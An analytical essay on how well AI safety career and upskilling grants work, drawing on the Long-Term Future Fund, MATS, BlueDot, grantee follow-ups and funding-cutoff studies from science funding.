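This problem is probably worse for career grants. In the comments, Zhang argued that a funder should let others form their own opinion of published work in a field they know, but should pass on its judgement of an applicant's character, or of work it had seen in private. A funder supporting someone's career needs that information, which the applicant is unlikely to volunteer, while a funder paying for a known research project can do without much of it. Parikh said the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had shared information semi-systematically for about a year, but that data protection made this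 hard for most applications.

Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, thought funders should worry more about missing rare successes. If one of 100 projects does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, funding them all gains 600 units, which is better than carefully choosing ten and missing the best one. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that a bad grant in this field can do much more harm than wasting the money, for example if it pays for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing. Chen agreed that careful selection would matter more if the worst projects did as much harm as the best did good. His own company supported his view, since Y Combinator had turned it down. Zhang also gave an example of a funder being too cautious. He had investigated some minor worries about an applicant, then found that another funder had already paid for the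 work. As far as he could tell, none of the worries came true.

### What a checkable career grant would state

Fund managers have sometimes written down parts of a checkable standard. Gleave's forecast about Sören Mindermann's research direction included a probability and a deadline. In 2019 another manager named researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, as outside judges for three grants. In March 2023 a mathematician received $5,300 to study machine learning, with the easily checked goal of replicating an interpretability paper.

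A full statement would put these parts together before the fund paid anything. For a $30,000 grant for six months of study, it might look like this:

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Work during the grant | Replicate one published experiment and post the code |
| Career result | At least six months of paid AI safety work, not funded by the same grantmaker |
| Deadline | Two years after the grant ends |
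| Chance with the grant | 50% |
| Chance without it | 35% |
| Other careers that count | AI policy, but not general software engineering |
| Who decides | Someone outside the fund |
| What would rule out a renewal | No replication and no good explanation |

Fund managers should forecast each recipient's career result but not make it a condition of the grant. If recipients had to achieve it, some would take any safety job before the deadline, even after learning that they would do better elsewhere.

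Checking whether 50% was a good estimate takes many grants. If the managers gave a hundred recipients a 50% chance each and were right, about 50 should succeed, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 40 or above 60. The 35% is harder to check, because nobody sees what a recipient would have done without the money. One way to estimate it is to use the changes in the LTFF's bar. An applicant who averaged 2.3 would have got a grant in mid-2022 but a rejection in early 2023. The fund could have followed applicants with that score from both periods and compared their outcomes. Its managers thought these people equally promising, and they judged most carefully at scores close to the bar. The comparison would still need to allow for changes in the job market between the two years.

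## What became of the people funded

The main public check on the LTFF's recipients is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He looked at grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds at least two years after the fund announced them. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google and two online forums. He had the fund's published reasons for each grant but not the applications. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how well they had met expectations.

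| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations and six had unknown outcomes, so the success rate was between 48% and 74%. Sempere put it at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants. He found that rate disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. When he followed up on some recipients with little about them online, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so finding nothing online is weak evidence that a grant failed.

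Sempere judged projects rather than careers. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, though he said it was still uncertain whether the videos produced researchers or donors. He rated a grant to a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, mainly because the centre had survived and was still holding events.

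By Sempere's count, only one of the grants was for upskilling, so his results provide almost no evidence on whether paying people to study works. But recipients who already had experience of what they applied to do seemed to do much better than the rest, which is a discouraging sign because a beginner who wants time to study usually has no such experience. He kept most of his individual verdicts private because a mistaken one could hurt the person concerned, so outsiders can't check them.

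### The review the LTFF promised

The LTFF representative who described the fund's lightweight internal checks to a reader in 2023 also said the fund was evaluating past grants, particularly those for upskilling. The fund expected to publish these evaluations eventually and hoped to share more solid data within a few months. The reader said the success rate would affect how often they recommended upskilling to others.

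No such review seems to have appeared before the fund closed three years later. In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing statement, Caleb Parikh gave no figures on what recipients had gone on to do. EA Funds called the fund "highly impactful" and noted that many organisations and people had received their first funding from it. That early support is valuable, but it doesn't show what the people funded did afterwards.

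In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal named seven grants or recipients that stood out as "great", including Manifold Markets, a podcast, a forecasting tournament, two researchers and MATS. None was a beginner whom the fund had paid to study. But most upskilling grants were recent when she wrote, so their recipients had had little time to stand out.

An outsider could now look up many of the recipients, but not the 52 whom Bergal and colleagues left out of their public report at the recipients' request. Even a small funder can follow up with the people it funds. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs its own grants programme, published one-year and three-year reports from recipients in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. Many recipients had not replied, and many said the request had gone to their spam folder.

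The Transformative AI Fund plans quarterly reports that will include some assessment of impact. It promised the first by the end of 2026.

### One upskilling grant

Jay Bailey, a software engineer, published a detailed account of five months on an LTFF upskilling grant. He had three and a half years of industry experience and a degree from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world. His only background in machine learning was half of an online course. The fund gave him 75% of what he had been earning as a contractor, plus money for tutoring and computing. He had hoped to do about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and did about 20 hours of work, most of it concentrated. At the end of the grant, MATS invited him to Berkeley for two months of full-time alignment research.

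Bailey thought all this would have taken him much longer without the grant. He said tutors sped up his learning, and advice from people at the labs where he wanted to work let him skip a lot of mathematics he had thought he needed. He had also left part of his plan open. When he saw that transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots, mattered more than the reinforcement learning he had been studying, he switched, which he said helped him get into MATS. A grant that held him to his original syllabus might have worked less well.

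But one success can't show how often upskilling grants succeed. People who get into a prestigious programme have more reason to write about it than people who study for six months and return to their old jobs. Bailey was also already studying in his spare time, so he might have reached the same point later without the grant. His success was a place in more training, and he planned to apply for another grant if he could not find a job afterwards.

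### What training programmes found

BlueDot has better numbers because it tried to trace everyone it had accepted onto its 2022 alignment course. Of those 342 people, 18 were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. BlueDot searched for each person online and sent a survey in January 2024. It estimated that 123 were working about full-time in the field by then, an increase of 105.

Only 20 of the 105 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, because they either planned to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot believed most of these 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot claimed only to have sped them up and made them more effective.

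The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each additional person in the field if the course deserves credit for all 105, and £7,500 if it deserves credit for only the 20. Neither figure is quite right, because some of the 85 might have tried and failed to enter the field without the course, and some of the 20 might have discovered AI safety elsewhere, especially as opportunities in the field grew. Even £7,500 is well below the LTFF's average grant of $34,600, although some of these people may have needed a grant later to complete the move.

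BlueDot Impact currently advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't say what counts as impactful.

The newest detailed figures from MATS come from a survey that 123 alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025. MATS lists the share working at AI safety organisations as 83% to 100% in each cohort, but its written summary of the same survey gives 50% to 80% or more, so the exact share is unclear. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These are all forms of career capital, and the answers suggest that MATS provides several that a solo study grant mostly can't.

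In a recruitment post for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni, out of 446 fellows so far, worked directly in AI safety or security. Similarly, 78% of respondents to its 2024 survey were doing alignment work. But that 78% included 29% who were doing independent research, which is often precarious. One former fellow told MATS that "working with short term grants is too stressful". A funder that counts independent research as a successful outcome may be counting people who are still living on its own grants.

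### Who gets the credit

MATS accepts a small fraction of its applicants, and many of them would probably have done well anyway. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026) argued in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme. The LTFF also selected for dedication, so a high success rate among its recipients would likewise be weak evidence that the grants helped. However, people willing to work unpaid for a few months might still not have found a mentor and an office on their own, and the stipend mattered to the other 70% of respondents.

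Several programmes can also claim the same person. Chris Clay collected the profiles of 647 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships and found that 139 had done at least one other fellowship. Bailey had studied an AI safety course with a discussion group, received help from the charity AI Safety Support, held an LTFF grant and then gone to MATS. All four could reasonably list him as a success, but adding up their lists would count him four times. He may have needed every step, in which case a donor could not learn what one more grant would achieve from any fair division of the credit.

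Survey results are also uncertain because many people don't reply. The 78% from 2024 came from 72 replies, which was 46% of the alumni MATS asked. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. It is probably in the upper part of that range, because MATS alumni are easy to find and few seem to have left the field, but the survey is missing too many replies to confirm this. Public profiles help, as BlueDot's search showed, though they also miss people whose work is private.

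Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their results. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but never published the investigations, and that MATS was updating its own analysis.

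### Applicants just above and below the line

Studies of science funding have partly avoided these problems by comparing applicants who scored just above a funder's cut-off, and received grants, with those who scored just below it and did not. The two groups are usually very similar, so if their careers diverge, the grant is the most likely reason.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants who narrowly won a grant from a Dutch scheme for young scientists with those who narrowly missed one. According to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), narrow winners from 2000 to 2008 were 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018 than those who narrowly missed. This is good evidence that one early grant can affect a career for a decade or more.

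In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who had narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH grant system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. But those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, against 13.3% for the winners. Wang and colleagues concluded that the setback had probably improved the researchers who stayed, because the loss of weaker researchers did not seem to explain the whole gap.

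A much larger study casts doubt on that conclusion. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* summarises an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America. The researchers suggest that rejected scientists tend to apply again only if their work is going well, which makes those who reapply look stronger.

The same study shows that a simple success rate can mislead. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences between the people, and the rest could be due to chance, even with 1,699 applicants near the line. The winners' advantage came mainly from applying more often, since reviewers did not score them higher.

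This matters for career grants because rejection can discourage people. Suppose an LTFF applicant gives up on AI safety after a rejection, while a similar applicant gets a grant and carries on. Comparing the two makes it look as if the grant produced a career, but both might have carried on if the fund had never existed.

### Whether the LTFF could make the same comparison

The LTFF's scores and funding bar could support a comparison of this kind. Thomas-Walters proposed one for training programmes, with full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision as the main outcome. A researcher could find most of the results online without a survey. The funder would need either the applicants' consent or a sound legal reason to reuse their data.

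Ranking applicants by promise is imprecise, which makes it easier to compare those just above the funding bar with those just below it. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of its fellows, depending on the cohort. If the LTFF's managers were no better at prediction, people scoring 2.4 and 2.6 when the bar was 2.5 would have been nearly interchangeable.

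Unfortunately, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) applied its bar much less strictly than the Dutch scheme did. Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade* describes how that scheme used a hard threshold to divide a ranked list of weighted average scores. An LTFF manager who scored an application almost alone and knew where the bar was could put a favoured applicant just above it. The people on either side would then differ in whatever the manager had noticed. In 2023 the LTFF also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar while its finances were uncertain, and a researcher would want to count those applicants as narrow winners. Some of the narrow losers will have found money elsewhere, so comparing the winners with them would make the LTFF's grants look less useful than a comparison with people who got no grant at all.

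The sample may also be too small. Suppose that 50% of narrow winners and 35% of narrow losers end up working in AI safety. With 50 people on each side, a standard statistical test would detect that difference only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 170 people on each side, and more if the researcher had to adjust for differences in score. The LTFF handled 878 applications in its busiest reported year, but only some were for career grants, and fewer still were close to the bar. Researchers would probably need to combine data from several years or several funders.

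Kidd objected to a stricter test, in which MATS would choose among its best applicants at random. He said mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest people, and that the programme could not risk a weaker cohort when human-level AI was perhaps only a few years away. Thomas-Walters replied that MATS could look back at past applicants without changing any admissions decisions.

A person who selects applicants for ML4Good, another course provider, raised a more serious problem. They expected the best three people in a class of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cut-off would not cover those three. Another commenter worried that the method would understate a programme's impact if a few people did most of the good. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but it assumes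 that selectors can tell who the strongest are. Thomas-Walters cites a set of 60 junior researchers in which a senior researcher had initially rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average". Some of the applicants who will achieve the most may therefore be close to the cut-off, where a grant could decide whether they stay in the field. But if there are only one or two of them in every hundred applicants, a study with 170 people on each side of the cut-off could easily miss the grants' most valuable effect.
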